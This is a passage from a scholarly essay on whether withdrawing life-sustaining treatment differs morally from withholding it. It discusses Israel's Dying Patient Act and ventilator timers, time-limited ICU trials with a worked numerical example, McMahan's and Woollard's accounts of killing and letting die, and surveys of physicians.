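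The critics draw on *practice theory*, a family of views in social theory that explains people's actions by the shared practices those actions are part of. On this view, flicking a switch is only one part of withdrawing treatment, just as the final sprint is only one part of the Tour de France.

The circumstances of withholding and withdrawing treatment differ a good deal. Doctors often decide to withhold it within minutes, in an emergency, when the patient is unconscious and they cannot reach her family. They usually withdraw it after days or weeks of discussion with relatives and colleagues, and sometimes with lawyers. By then they know more about the prognosis and have cared for the patient themselves, and she will need different care as she dies. The critics conclude that no real case of withdrawing is entirely equivalent to a case of withholding, so the condition "other things being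 equal" never holds.

Even then, the thesis could be true, but doctors would never have to act on it. The critics anticipate this objection and answer that withdrawing and withholding, unlike killing and letting die, have no meaning outside medical practice. But even within medical practice, a doctor who treats two cases differently has to say which difference matters. Paula's doctors have cared for her for a week, and her parents have talked the decision over with their wider family. If anything, the extra thought gives the parents' request more weight.

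The critics acknowledge that the clearer prognosis that comes with time also counts in favour of withdrawing. Their argument is a good reason not to derive a clinical rule directly from the thesis. It does not support a general rule that stopping needs stronger reasons, because some of the differences it lists favour stopping and others favour continuing.

### Jewish law and Israel's Dying Patient Act

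Traditional Jewish law, or *Halakha*, distinguishes the two for a different reason. It holds that people should not intervene to end a life. Ravitsky (2005), in *Timers on ventilators*, explains this with a traditional image of the dying person as a flickering candle on which nobody may place a finger. Withholding treatment lets the candle burn out, while withdrawing it puts the candle out. Withdrawal is forbidden because of how it brings about death, even when death at that moment would be an ethically appropriate outcome.

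Authorities disagree about what this means for ventilators. *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* quotes a sixteenth-century text by Joseph Karo, which forbids pulling the pillow from under a dying person but allows removing something that delays the soul's departure, such as the noise of a woodchopper near the house. Removing a ventilator could be compared to either act. *Mechanical ventilation in medical departments*, a 2019 commentary from a Jerusalem hospital, is closer to the second comparison, since it describes removing the machine from a patient who will not breathe independently again as letting nature follow its course.

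Israeli judges were permissive about end-of-life decisions before parliament legislated. In an opinion about a toddler with Tay-Sachs disease, Justice Elon of the Supreme Court read Jewish law as allowing doctors, in principle, to disconnect a suffering patient (*Advance Directives in Israel*, 2023). In 1996 a court granted the request of Itay Arad, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Doctors disconnected his ventilator two years later.

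*The Dying Patient Law, 2005* is stricter. It grew out of a committee set up in 2000 by the health minister, a member of an ultra-Orthodox party, and led by Avraham Steinberg, a rabbi and physician. The law applies to patients with an incurable condition who would live no more than six months even with treatment. A competent patient who does not want her life prolonged may refuse a ventilator. But once she is on one, section 21 does not permit doctors to withdraw it if she is liable to die as a result, even if she wants them to. The ban covers *continuous treatment*, which by its nature runs without interruption. But doctors may decline to renew *cyclical treatment*, such as dialysis, in which one cycle clearly ends before the next begins.

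Section 21 of the Israeli law also lets doctors leave a continuous treatment off if it stopped unintentionally and the patient did not want her life prolonged. This is very close to the result that Wilkinson and colleagues called absurd in their imagined accident with Paula's ventilator. If the wrong lies in the act of stopping treatment, the rule makes sense, because nobody chose to stop it. The charge of absurdity is more effective against the view that stopping wrongs the patient, since she loses the same thing whether doctors stop the treatment or leave it off after an accident.

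The distinction also shaped Israel's plans for the pandemic. In the *Israeli Position Paper* on triage during COVID-19, a national commission advised doctors to consider withholding further dialysis or blood-pressure drugs from ventilated patients who had deteriorated and had little chance of survival. The members split roughly equally on whether to take a patient with slim chances off the ventilator.

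### Ventilators with timers

A ban on disconnecting ventilators can leave patients on them against their will, and Ravitsky warns that some would refuse a ventilator for fear of this. The committee's solution was to make ventilation a cyclical treatment. Under the statute, an otherwise continuous treatment counts as cyclical if doctors planned in advance to give it in cycles, using suitable technology. The committee had in mind a timer like those Orthodox Jews use to control electrical devices on the Sabbath. Staff would set the ventilator to run for a limited time, such as a week, and it would then stop unless somebody extended it. A minority of the committee saw no difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment, but accepted the timer as a practical compromise.

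The idea of putting ventilators on timers was older than the law. Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, traces it to 1978, when the manager of a religious hospital proposed it to the hospital's rabbi. The rabbi approved, but the plan was not carried out. Eight years after the law passed, Siegel-Itzkovich reported in *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* that the health ministry had set aside money for ten timers at 50,000 shekels each. The timers would run for 24 hours and give a warning after 12, but technical problems had delayed them.

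Hadassah Medical Center's *Safety of the Automatic Respiration Transfer System- Timer* describes a trial planned for 20 patients. When its timer ran out, the device would stop the ventilator and leave the patient on continuous positive airway pressure, which helps keep the airways open but does not breathe for them. The trial register lists the study's status as unknown. According to *Advance Directives in Israel*, hospitals never put timers on ventilators, so ventilation remained a continuous treatment that doctors may not withdraw.

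Barilan argues that a timer conflicts with safety. Engineers design ventilators not to stop by accident, whereas a timer makes the patient's life depend on someone resetting it. Yet hospitals already move patients using ventilators that run on pressurised oxygen and stop if nobody changes the tank. Barilan points out that these are in practice a cyclical treatment, but the committee never discussed them. He suspects the members thought of them as life-saving equipment and so did not consider letting one run out.

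Ravitsky, who did research for the committee, argues that a timer is not merely a trick to disguise the act of stopping. She compares disconnecting a patient to using tainted evidence to convict someone who is guilty. In both cases an improper procedure leads to a justified outcome, so looking for a proper procedure is not deceptive. Wilkinson and Savulescu's potassium pump, which kills the patient unless a nurse deactivates it, does not count against her argument. That example shows that an omission cannot excuse a bad outcome, while Ravitsky assumes the outcome is acceptable and asks only about the means. Some rabbis disagree with her even about the means. *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life* notes that some authorities accept not resetting a timer, while others require doctors to use every means of prolonging life.

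Whether a timer removes the moral difference depends on why stopping was supposed to be worse. If stopping is wrong because it is an intervention, or because it actively causes the death, a timer removes the wrong, because nobody switches anything off. But a timer does not remove patient A's claim to the ventilator if she has built her plans on it or won it in a fair toss. A hospital that let her time run out in order to give the machine to B would violate that claim just as much as one that disconnected her. Her claim would be weaker if the doctors had offered her only a week to begin with, but they could make that offer without a timer.

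Even for someone who objects only to the intervention, it matters when staff fit the timer. If they fit it at the start, nobody has yet decided to let the patient die, and each cycle brings a real choice. Barilan also considers letting a patient move, at her own request, from an ordinary ventilator to one with a timer, so that she can later choose to let it lapse. If she has already decided to let it lapse before she moves, the timer is hard to distinguish from a delayed off switch.

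Without timers, Israeli courts have allowed another method. In 2014 a patient with ALS asked to come off a ventilator, and the court accepted the attorney general's suggestion to gradually lower the oxygen it supplied to 21%, the level in ordinary air, which would not keep the patient alive. Library of Congress (2015) records that the Movement for a Jewish State attacked the decision, saying it harmed the breakthrough that had led to the 2005 law. A blog post, *My life now is hell and I want to end it* (2025), describes the more recent case of Michael Podolsky, a 44-year-old man with ALS who died in September 2025 after a Tel Aviv court granted his request to reduce his life support.

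Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2018) interviewed Israeli physicians and found that they do not always keep to the statute's limits on withdrawing ventilation. Lowering the oxygen complies with the wording of those limits because the machine stays connected and running. But somebody turns the oxygen down after deciding to let the patient die, so this method disguises an act of stopping, whereas a timer fitted at the start would not.

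## The view that not starting can be the worse choice

A rule against stopping treatment can also deter people from starting it. Ravitsky feared that Israeli patients would refuse a ventilator because they might never get off it. Paula's parents would have had a similar problem if they had known the hospital's policy during the labour. Refusing resuscitation on the spot would have been their only sure way to avoid weeks of intensive care they might not want.

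The intensive care specialist Jean-Louis Vincent argued that withdrawing treatment may even be preferable to withholding it. Levin and Sprung (2005), who disagree, discuss his example of a frail, elderly patient with pneumonia whose prognosis is poor but uncertain. Vincent would admit her for an "ICU test", a trial of intensive care that ends if she does not improve. If her doctors leave her on the ward, they will never find out whether she would have recovered in intensive care. Vincent also worried that doctors who could not withdraw treatment later would hesitate to start it in emergencies. Cameron and colleagues had the same worry about the pandemic, when doctors who feared a shortage might have become reluctant to ventilate patients. *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* (Strand, Sandman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which some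 members of the public judged withholding worse than withdrawing. The chance to test a treatment may help explain why.

Levin and Sprung reply that doctors in doubt should admit the patient whatever the rules on stopping treatment. That is reasonable if she will either recover or die within days, but harder to accept if treatment might keep her alive for years in a condition she would have hated.

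### A worked example

Suppose a treatment gives 30% of patients a full recovery, worth 1. It leaves the other 70% in a very bad condition, worth −0.5 if treatment continues and −0.05 if doctors stop it after a week. Patients who never start it die, which is worth 0. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a week is enough to tell the two groups apart.

| Policy | Value for the 30% who can recover | Value for the other 70% | Average value |
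|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, and stop after a week if it fails | 1 | −0.05 | 0.265 |
| Start, with no freedom to stop | 1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The second policy averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.05) = 0.265. The third averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05, which is worse than never starting. A doctor who cannot stop treatment should therefore not start it, and as a result, of every 100 patients, 30 who would have recovered with treatment die.

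The freedom to stop also lowers the chance of recovery at which treatment is worth trying. With the same values, a doctor who cannot stop should start only if that chance is above one in three, compared with about one in 20 for a doctor who can.

### Severe brain injury

In *Burying our mistakes*, Graham (2020) argues that doctors and families face this problem after severe brain injury. It can take weeks or months to predict how far a patient will recover, yet up to half of decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment come within 72 hours of admission. Doctors also disagree about prognosis. When researchers described one hypothetical patient to 455 specialists, about a third agreed that the outcome after a year would be unfavourable, a third disagreed, and the rest were neutral.

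Families decide early partly because of what doctors call the *window of opportunity*. In the first days, the patient is unstable and may need a ventilator, so withholding or withdrawing treatment will probably lead to death. Later, he may breathe on his own but remain severely disabled. If his family then concludes that he would not have wanted to live like this, they may have to wait for an infection that doctors can leave untreated. To avoid that risk, some families choose to let the patient die early, which gives up his chance of a good recovery.

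The number of recoveries lost this way is uncertain. Graham cites an estimate that 26% of cardiac arrest patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within 72 hours would otherwise have survived, and that 64% of those survivors would have recovered well. These figures may not hold for head injuries. In a study of 189 patients with severe head injuries and the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness, 13% were living independently six months later.

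Graham proposes treating patients aggressively at first if their prognosis is uncertain and their wishes are unknown. Once it is clear that a patient will not recover to a level he would accept, doctors should presume in favour of withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, including tube feeding. Families could wait for a more certain prognosis without losing the option of letting the patient die, since doctors can stop tube feeding long after he has come off the ventilator. English law has allowed this since *Bland*. The proposal does not help a patient who can breathe and swallow but remains in a condition he would have rejected, because he has no life-sustaining treatment to withdraw.

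Graham's proposal requires only that withholding and withdrawing are both permissible when treatment no longer benefits the patient, so it does not rely on the equivalence thesis. Someone who thinks withdrawing needs stronger reasons than withholding can accept the proposal, as long as a clearly hopeless prognosis is a strong enough reason.

### Time-limited trials

A *time-limited trial* is much like the defined treatment period that Wilkinson and Savulescu suggest. Doctors and the patient or family agree in advance how they will judge the treatment, such as by whether the patient can breathe without the tube, and meet again at the end of the trial to decide what to do. *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (Rußwurm, 2025) traces the idea to a US presidential commission in 1983. The commission argued that doctors can safely rule out a benefit only after trying the treatment, so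 they have a stronger reason to stop a treatment that has failed than to withhold one because its benefit is uncertain.

Experts generally recommend about a week, but little evidence supports any particular length. Rußwurm cites one study that found four days best for patients with advanced solid tumours. In another, predictions for patients over 80 improved until the seventh day and then levelled off, with about 30% of the uncertainty remaining. Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, report that the period of uncertainty also depends on how frail and ill the patient is. A week would be far too short for many brain injuries.

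In March 2024, Rußwurm searched the literature and found only one prospective study that had measured the effects of these trials. In *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021) trained doctors at three public teaching hospitals in California to offer time-limited trials by default to patients who seemed unlikely to benefit from intensive care. They compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it, fewer than the 130 they had planned for each group.

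| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose families had a formal meeting | 60% | 96% |
| Median day of the first meeting | 5.5 | 1 |
| Patients on a ventilator | 86% | 73% |
| Median stay in intensive care | 8.7 days | 7.4 days |
| Deaths in hospital | 58.4% | 58.3% |

The shorter stays came mostly from patients who died, whose median stay fell from 10.1 to 7.4 days. Among survivors it fell only from 7.8 to 7.3. Rußwurm sees this as a promising sign that trials can identify the patients who will not benefit from further treatment. But Chang and colleagues did not randomise patients, and the training in their study also led doctors to meet families much earlier, which alone could have shortened stays. The groups were also so small that the study could easily have missed a ten-percentage-point difference in death rates.

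The study does not test whether the freedom to stop leads doctors to admit people they would otherwise turn away, which is the main part of Vincent's argument. All the patients were already in intensive care. Hashimoto, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial*, describe a planned trial in emergency departments that could come closer to testing this, because doctors there often have not yet decided whether to start. In December 2025, Kruser, Wiegmann and colleagues, in *Optimising time-limited trials in acute respiratory failure*, still found little evidence on how to conduct time-limited trials, and were observing how six intensive care units use them.

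### The costs to patients and families

Most patients find intensive care very unpleasant, and those who die there may lose the chance of a peaceful death elsewhere. Donaldson (2021), in *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, argues that for patients with little chance of survival, a trial offers a small chance of benefit and a high chance of this harm. In the worked example, the harm of a failed trial is only 0.05. At a 30% chance of recovery, that harm would have to exceed 0.43 before never starting became the better choice. At a 5% chance, it would only have to exceed about 0.053. Donaldson's objection is therefore strongest for patients with the lowest chance of recovery, whom doctors would also be unlikely to treat if they weren't free to stop.

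A trial can also give a family new hope and make it harder for them to let go if it fails. Ten and Tsai (2026) describe a composite case in *Between doing everything or letting go*. A young man has a cardiac arrest and shows no meaningful neurological recovery. His father wants treatment to continue, his mother fears that he would not want more suffering, and his wife cannot decide. After the agreed one-week trial he is no better, and his parents gradually accept comfort care. His wife asks how stopping could respect the wishes of a man who always talked about their future.

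Ten and Tsai think the trial was worthwhile even though it did not produce agreement, because it gave the family time to talk and grieve. Rußwurm also suggests that time to adjust may ease the burden on relatives. According to Sviri and colleagues, at least a third of people who make treatment decisions for a patient experience stress, guilt or doubt, often for months and sometimes for years. Chang and colleagues found no change in family satisfaction, but only 69 families answered their survey, and they caution that the survey may have missed discomfort with the trials.

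If the family refuses to let treatment end, the doctors may have to continue, which leaves the patient where they would be if the doctors had never been free to stop. In the worked example, never starting becomes the better choice only if this happens in at least about 84% of failed trials. The risk of an occasional refusal is therefore a weak reason to withhold treatment from everyone, though the risk of refusal matters much more where the law or local custom makes stopping nearly impossible.

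### Self-fulfilling prognoses

A poor prognosis can come true because doctors act on it. Graham gives the example of a test that stimulates a nerve and records the brain's electrical response. Patients with no response on either side of the brain usually do badly, and many doctors treat this result as a reliable warning. But in many of the studies that support this belief, doctors may have withdrawn treatment from such patients. Some patients may have died because treatment stopped, and their deaths then make other doctors more likely to stop treating similar patients.

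The same thing can happen within a time-limited trial. One study of cancer patients found that those whose organ failure worsened after five days of intensive care were likely to die, and suggested reassessing treatment after at least six days. The *Consensus statement for cancer patients requiring intensive care support* points out that almost all the patients who died after the fifth day had limits on their treatment, so nobody knows how they would have done with full treatment.

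In the worked example, 30 of every 100 patients would recover if doctors didn't give up too early. Suppose that doctors do give up too early on 10 of those 30. The average value falls from 0.265 to 0.16, which is still better than never starting. But the hospital's records now show a recovery rate of 20%. Doctors who rely on that figure may give up even earlier on the next patients, and they will find no evidence of the mistake in the records.

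Levin and Sprung suspect that this happens in practice. In their experience, once staff accept withdrawal as an option, they propose it before trying everything. Levin and Sprung prefer a "withholding test", in which doctors continue the present treatment but add nothing new. In a large European study, 11% of patients from whom doctors withheld treatment survived, compared with about 1% of those from whom doctors withdrew it. Levin and Sprung acknowledge that the two groups may have differed from the start. Some patients in the first group may never have needed the treatment that doctors had decided to withhold.

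Never starting treatment does not avoid the problem. If a hospital refuses a ventilator to every patient with a certain kind of injury and they all die, its records will seem to show that the injury is always fatal. A trial of treatment gives some patients the chance to prove the prognosis wrong, if it lasts long enough.

### A difference between acts or in knowledge

Two changes to the worked example separate the value of stopping from the value of information. First, suppose that a harmless scan could show before treatment which patients would recover. Doctors would treat those 30% and withhold treatment from the rest, for an average value of 0.3. This is better than the 0.265 from starting treatment for everyone and stopping after a week, because nobody goes through a failed trial. Second, suppose that there is no scan and a week of treatment reveals nothing. A doctor who started treating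 everyone and stopped a week later would do worse than one who never started.

So the advantage of starting comes from what doctors learn, and stopping has no special merit. Rußwurm's advice fits this, since he sees no value in time-limited trials for patients whose prognosis is already dismal. Ten and Tsai might still value the time such a trial gives a family, but that benefit also does not depend on stopping being morally better than not starting.

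The argument is compatible with the equivalence thesis, because Wilkinson and colleagues already count a changed prognosis as an exception. It is also compatible with the view that stopping is worse in itself. Someone with that view could subtract a penalty for each withdrawal in the worked example, and starting would still be the better choice unless the penalty exceeded about 0.38. Only someone who thinks stopping is always forbidden has to reject the trial.

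The argument does not always favour starting. A patient with a slowly progressing disease can often wait a month before starting a drug, so her doctors can learn more before treating her. Surgeons cannot undo the removal of an organ if it proves to be a mistake. Refusing a ventilator to someone who cannot breathe is just as final, so the case for a trial is strongest in intensive care.

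## The view that it depends on who started the process and what keeps it going

McMahan examines cases in which someone actively removes help that was keeping another person alive. He judges that some of those who remove it kill the victim and others only let the victim die. If he is right, "withdrawing" covers two morally different kinds of act, though people on both sides of the dispute about equivalence usually treat it as one and ask whether it is worse than not starting. Whether withdrawing is equivalent to withholding would then depend on which kind a doctor performs.

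### The boy, the pipe and the net

Two of McMahan's cases involve people who remove a protection they provided. In the first, a Dutch boy sees a dyke cracking and plugs the crack with his finger. After many hours nobody has come to help, so he pulls his finger out and leaves, and the dyke bursts and floods the town. In the second, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply. A year later he removes the seal, and people die from drinking the water. McMahan judges that the boy lets the townspeople die but that the worker kills. The boy protected the town only while he kept his finger in the crack, whereas the worker's seal needed nothing more from him.

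A rescuer can also take back help before it has begun to work. In one case, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. Before it catches him, she moves it to a second building to save more people. McMahan holds that she lets the man die, but that if the man's enemy took the net while her back was turned, the enemy would kill him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule behind these verdicts. Removing a barrier to harm counts as merely allowing the harm if and only if the person removing the barrier provided it, and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

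| Case | Removes own aid? | Self-sustaining? | Already working? | McMahan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy takes his finger from the dyke | Yes | No | Yes | Lets die |
| The worker unseals the pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kills |
| The firefighter moves her net | Yes | Yes | No | Lets die |
| The enemy takes the net | No | Yes | No | Kills |
| A doctor switches off a ventilator | Yes | No | Yes | Lets die |
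| An intruder switches off the same ventilator | No | No | Yes | Kills |

McMahan (1993) adds that the agent must not have caused the victim's need for help. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, explain that he does not regard this condition as strictly necessary. McMahan says that if a man infects someone with a deadly disease, keeps the victim alive and then stops, stopping is letting die, but it turns the earlier infection into a killing.

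Someone who started a harmful process seems to owe more than a bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poisoner who has put a lethal dose in a teapot and still has time to warn the person who will drink from it. She ought to give the warning even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning, although saving five people normally comes before saving one. But she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. The philosopher Jason Hanna concludes that failing to stop a harm one has started is worse than merely allowing harm, but not as bad as doing harm.

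### What the rule implies for equivalence

By McMahan's rule, a boy who stops plugging the crack after an hour lets people die, just as a boy who never plugs it does. Stopping differs from not starting only when the aid is complete and lasts by itself, like the worker's, or when somebody else provided it. A worker who unseals the pipe kills people, while one who never seals it lets them die. If killing is harder to justify than letting die, the worker's case looks like a counterexample to the equivalence thesis.

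A fair test must give the worker the same reason for both choices. If sealing the pipe was dangerous, he had an excuse for not sealing it that he lacks when he removes the seal. Suppose instead that only this seal would stop a gas leak elsewhere, and that nobody has neglected other repairs because of the seal. A reader who thinks the worker was permitted to use the seal on the gas leak at the start, but may not move it there now, has a counterexample. It would apply only to finished aid, so it would not show that switching off a ventilator is worse than never connecting it.

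McMahan is unsure how much the line between killing and letting die matters. In the abstract, he describes his aims as "partly constructive and partly skeptical". On the last page, he asks whether the way someone acts on one occasion could really matter more than the whole of the life that will be lost.

### The doctor and the intruder

The doctor and the intruder flick the same switch, and the patient dies of the same disease. According to McMahan, the cases differ in what each person was contributing beforehand. The doctor was helping to keep the patient alive, and the patient needed her to continue, whereas the intruder was contributing nothing and the patient only needed him not to interfere.

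The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a reason this might matter morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that someone whom an agent lets die loses only life he would have had with that agent's help. People have a weaker claim to what an agent is giving them than to what they have independently of her. A ventilated patient therefore has a stronger complaint against the intruder, who takes away what other people are giving, than against someone who withdraws her own help.

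McMahan argues that aid can be unfinished even when the provider has nothing more to do. A ventilator may seem to sustain itself because it can run for hours without anyone touching it, but, as Persson and Savulescu quote him, the machine "draws continuously on the provider's resources and exacts opportunity costs from him". While one patient is using it, the hospital cannot use it for another.

The intruder's motives might explain the verdict instead. In *Getting Real About Killing and Allowing to Die*, Stumpf and Rogalski (2021) describe a version in which he is a greedy nephew who wants his inheritance sooner. In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, Rickless (2011) argues that removing an obstacle to harm is always morally equivalent to allowing the harm. He thinks that malice distorts people's judgement of McMahan's enemy, and that a passer-by who moved the firefighter's net to save five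 people would merely allow the first man's death.

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard describes a man who moves a net from under a falling person to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard thinks he merely allows the death, and may do so, if the net is his own, but does harm and acts wrongly if it belongs to the falling person. His motive is equally good in both versions, so malice cannot fully explain the difference. Rickless's passer-by case does not refute her, because saving five lives might justify moving the net even if that counts as harming the person it would have caught.

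The same test applies in a hospital. Suppose a father disconnects a stranger from a ventilator so that his daughter can have it. His motive is better than the nephew's, but by McMahan's rule he also kills, whereas a doctor who moves the ventilator under a rationing policy lets the first patient die. Opponents of rationing may still think she acts wrongly.

Under McMahan's rule, a doctor who switched off a ventilator out of hatred would also be letting her patient die. *Prolonging Life* describes Brown, a doctor who stays at his bridge game instead of visiting a sick child who is relying on him. If the child dies, Brown is legally liable although he has done nothing to her. So McMahan's rule does not by itself entitle anyone to switch off a ventilator. The doctor still needs a good reason, such as that the patient refuses the treatment or does not benefit from it.

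### Whose barrier is it?

Woollard's account depends on who has a claim to the barrier, while McMahan's depends partly on who provided it. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, describes a case in which the two accounts give different verdicts. A car with someone inside is rolling towards a cliff. A large rock in its path would stop it, but a man moves the rock away. On Woollard's account, he merely allows the death if the rock does not belong to the person in the car, but he does her harm if she owns the rock and put it there to protect herself. On McMahan's account, he kills her either way, because he did not provide the rock.

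Many readers will side with McMahan here, since the man removes the only thing between the passenger and the cliff. But Woollard has a principled reason for her verdict. She thinks people's bodies and belongings are really theirs only if others may not interfere with them and their owners need not always give them up to whoever needs them more. Moving the rock interferes with something of the passenger's if she owns the rock, but not if nobody does.

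On Woollard's account, a barrier also counts as the victim's if its owner has authorised its use to protect her, or if she has a claim to it that does not rest on need. The intruder does harm because the hospital has authorised the use of its ventilator to protect the patient. The doctor does not do harm if the hospital may end that authorisation. In McGee and Carter's example, A wins the last ventilator in a fair coin toss. If winning gave her a claim that does not rest on need, a doctor who gives the machine to B may be doing her harm. Under McMahan's rule, the same act would count as letting A die.

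Other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is morally like letting die unless the victim needs a resource that belongs to someone other than the agent. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. On their view, switching off a ventilator could require somewhat stronger reasons than never connecting it, even for the doctor who supplied it. Their argument would not apply to a doctor who lets a prescription lapse, because she removes no barrier.

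### Is the rule circular?

Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan builds moral judgements into his definition of letting die. Whether aid is self-sustaining depends partly on whether it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider, meaning resources the provider may rightfully use. They suspect that McMahan classes some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. If so, he cannot explain why they are permissible by calling them letting die.

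They also point out some strange results. By McMahan's rule, a man who breeds fish and then takes them out of his aquarium lets them die rather than kills them, because he provided the water. If one of the fish came from the sea, he kills that one and lets the others die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worse difficulty. Suppose an executioner pulls a lever, and a man with a noose around his neck falls through a trapdoor. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, the rule may imply that he merely lets the man die.

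Persson and Savulescu hold that someone lets a death happen only if it would still have happened had she made no decision. If a doctor fell asleep, the ventilator would keep running, so a doctor who switches it off causes the death. Their analysis also separates methods that the judges in *Bland* grouped together. Removing the feeding tube would cause the death, while not replacing an empty bag of food would let it happen. They see nothing wrong with causing death this way when it would have been permissible never to start treatment. They accept equivalence because they think the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight.

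Another case supports McMahan's view. A rescuer swims out to a drowning man, who panics and puts them both at risk of drowning, so the rescuer pushes him off. McMahan finds it absurd that trying to help could make the rescuer a killer. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescuer may be a killer and still act permissibly.

The charge of circularity is only partly right. Owning something does not make every use of it permissible. Woollard imagines a man who takes his own net from under a falling person just to save its expensive frame from heat damage, and many people would call that murder. We can therefore refer to ownership in a rule without assuming in advance which acts are wrong. But McMahan cannot claim that his distinction is free of moral assumptions, and a hospital that relies on the distinction has to show that it is entitled to take the ventilator back.

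### Pacemakers and other implanted devices

A pacemaker is a battery-powered device under the skin that sends electrical pulses to the heart. It runs for years on its own, and some patients would soon die without it. Doctors can turn it off from outside the body, so they don't have to violate the patient's bodily integrity by cutting it out. Suppose a dying woman whose heart depends on her pacemaker asks her cardiologist to turn it off.

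By McMahan's rule, the cardiologist resembles the worker more than the boy. He supplied the pacemaker, but it is already working and takes up no bed or staff that another patient could use. If the pacemaker is self-sustaining, he would kill the patient by turning it off, although he would only have let her die by never implanting it. Similarly, a patient with a torn artery could have refused surgery to repair it, but her right to refuse treatment does not entitle her to have the surgeon reopen the artery afterwards.

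A defender of turning off the pacemaker can reply that the treatment isn't finished. A repaired artery has healed, but the pacemaker has to keep sending pulses, and doctors have to check it and replace it when the battery runs down. Clearly, the patient may refuse the replacement. It would be odd if she could refuse next year's pulses but not today's, though someone who accepts Israel's distinction between cyclical and continuous treatment might defend that.

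Turning off the pacemaker also introduces no new cause of death, because the woman dies of the heart disease she already had. Persson and Savulescu contrast this with a case in which a patient's body has adapted so thoroughly to a drug that he dies of shock when doctors stop giving it. They would class that as killing, because the withdrawal creates a new cause of death. With the pacemaker, they would say that the cardiologist causes the death but the disease kills her, just as when a doctor switches off a ventilator. They don't think it matters whether the device sustains itself.

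Woollard instead considers who owns the device. If the pacemaker now belongs to the patient, a cardiologist who turned it off against her wishes would do her harm, even if he had supplied it. If she asks him to turn it off, he has the owner's permission. But opponents of euthanasia cannot rely on permission alone, since a patient can also ask for a lethal injection.

Stumpf and Rogalski describe how Woollard separates the two requests. A doctor who refuses to stop unwanted treatment keeps imposing it on the patient's body, while one who refuses to give a lethal injection imposes nothing. The cardiologist's case falls between these. If he refuses to turn off the pacemaker, he does nothing further to the patient, but the device he implanted keeps stimulating her heart against her will. That seems closer to unwanted ventilation than to withholding an injection, so Woollard's reasoning gives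 some support for turning it off. McMahan's rule supports doing so only if the pacemaker still counts as aid in progress.

Other implanted devices lead to different conclusions. A defibrillator gives a shock only when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm. Until then it is like the firefighter's net, in place but not yet operative, so by McMahan's rule the doctor who supplied it could turn it off without killing. An implanted heart pump may depend on batteries outside the body that the patient changes herself. The pump is not self-sustaining, but the patient does much to keep it running, so a doctor who turned it off would need to have her authority as well as to have helped supply it.

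### When one doctor starts and another stops

In hospitals, the person who stops a treatment is often not the one who started it. A junior doctor put Mr W, the patient with pneumonia, on a ventilator, but the consultant would be the one to take him off. If only the person who provided the aid can withdraw it without killing, the consultant seems to be in the same position as the intruder.

McMahan replies that one agent can act on behalf of another, or as part of a team. It makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the first one's net. Similarly, the hospital can count as a single agent that provides the ventilator through one employee and withdraws it through another. A nurse who secretly switched it off against the team's decision would not be acting for the hospital, so she would be in the intruder's position even if she had connected the patient herself.

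Persson and Savulescu answer that, in one clear sense, someone who removes aid does the same thing whatever authority she has. That is true of her movements and their physical effects. But authority often changes what a person has done to somebody else. Someone who collects a coat from a cloakroom at the owner's request does not steal it, although a thief would make the same movements.

It is less clear how large the single agent can be. If a national health service counts as the provider, an official who has never met the patient could order the ventilator switched off, and this would only be letting the patient die, not killing him. Some people will find this acceptable, since the service pays for the machine. Others will think the doctors at the bedside have taken on a responsibility that the official cannot cancel.

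Another reply is that the doctor who stops treatment acts for the patient. This fits the ordinary case in which a patient refuses further ventilation, whoever connected him. The two replies conflict when the hospital and the patient disagree. If a patient wants to come off a ventilator and the hospital refuses, a doctor who disconnects him acts for the patient but not for the hospital. If the hospital takes Mr West's ventilator to save Mr East, the doctor who disconnects Mr West acts for the hospital but not for him. Under McMahan's rule, this would count as letting Mr West die, but someone who thinks a doctor's authority to stop treatment must come from her patient will object that she had no authority to disconnect him.

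## What clinicians and the public think, and what that shows

Many doctors feel that withdrawing a treatment is worse than withholding it. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this feeling to bias, while Ursin thinks it can reflect a real moral difference. We can test these claims by asking how common the feeling is, who has it and what weakens it.

### Surveys of physicians

Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2016), in *US Physicians’ Opinions about Distinctions between Withdrawing and Withholding Life-Sustaining Treatment*, report a 2010 postal survey of physicians. In it, 61% said that withdrawing life-sustaining treatment is more psychologically difficult than withholding it, and 59% said that withdrawing is typically more ethically problematic. Yet 93% thought that physicians should always comply when a competent patient asks them to withdraw treatment. At least 52% must therefore believe both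 that withdrawing is typically more ethically problematic and that a physician should do it when a competent patient asks. These physicians may think that stopping treatment needs stronger reasons than not starting it, but they accept a competent patient's request as a strong enough reason.

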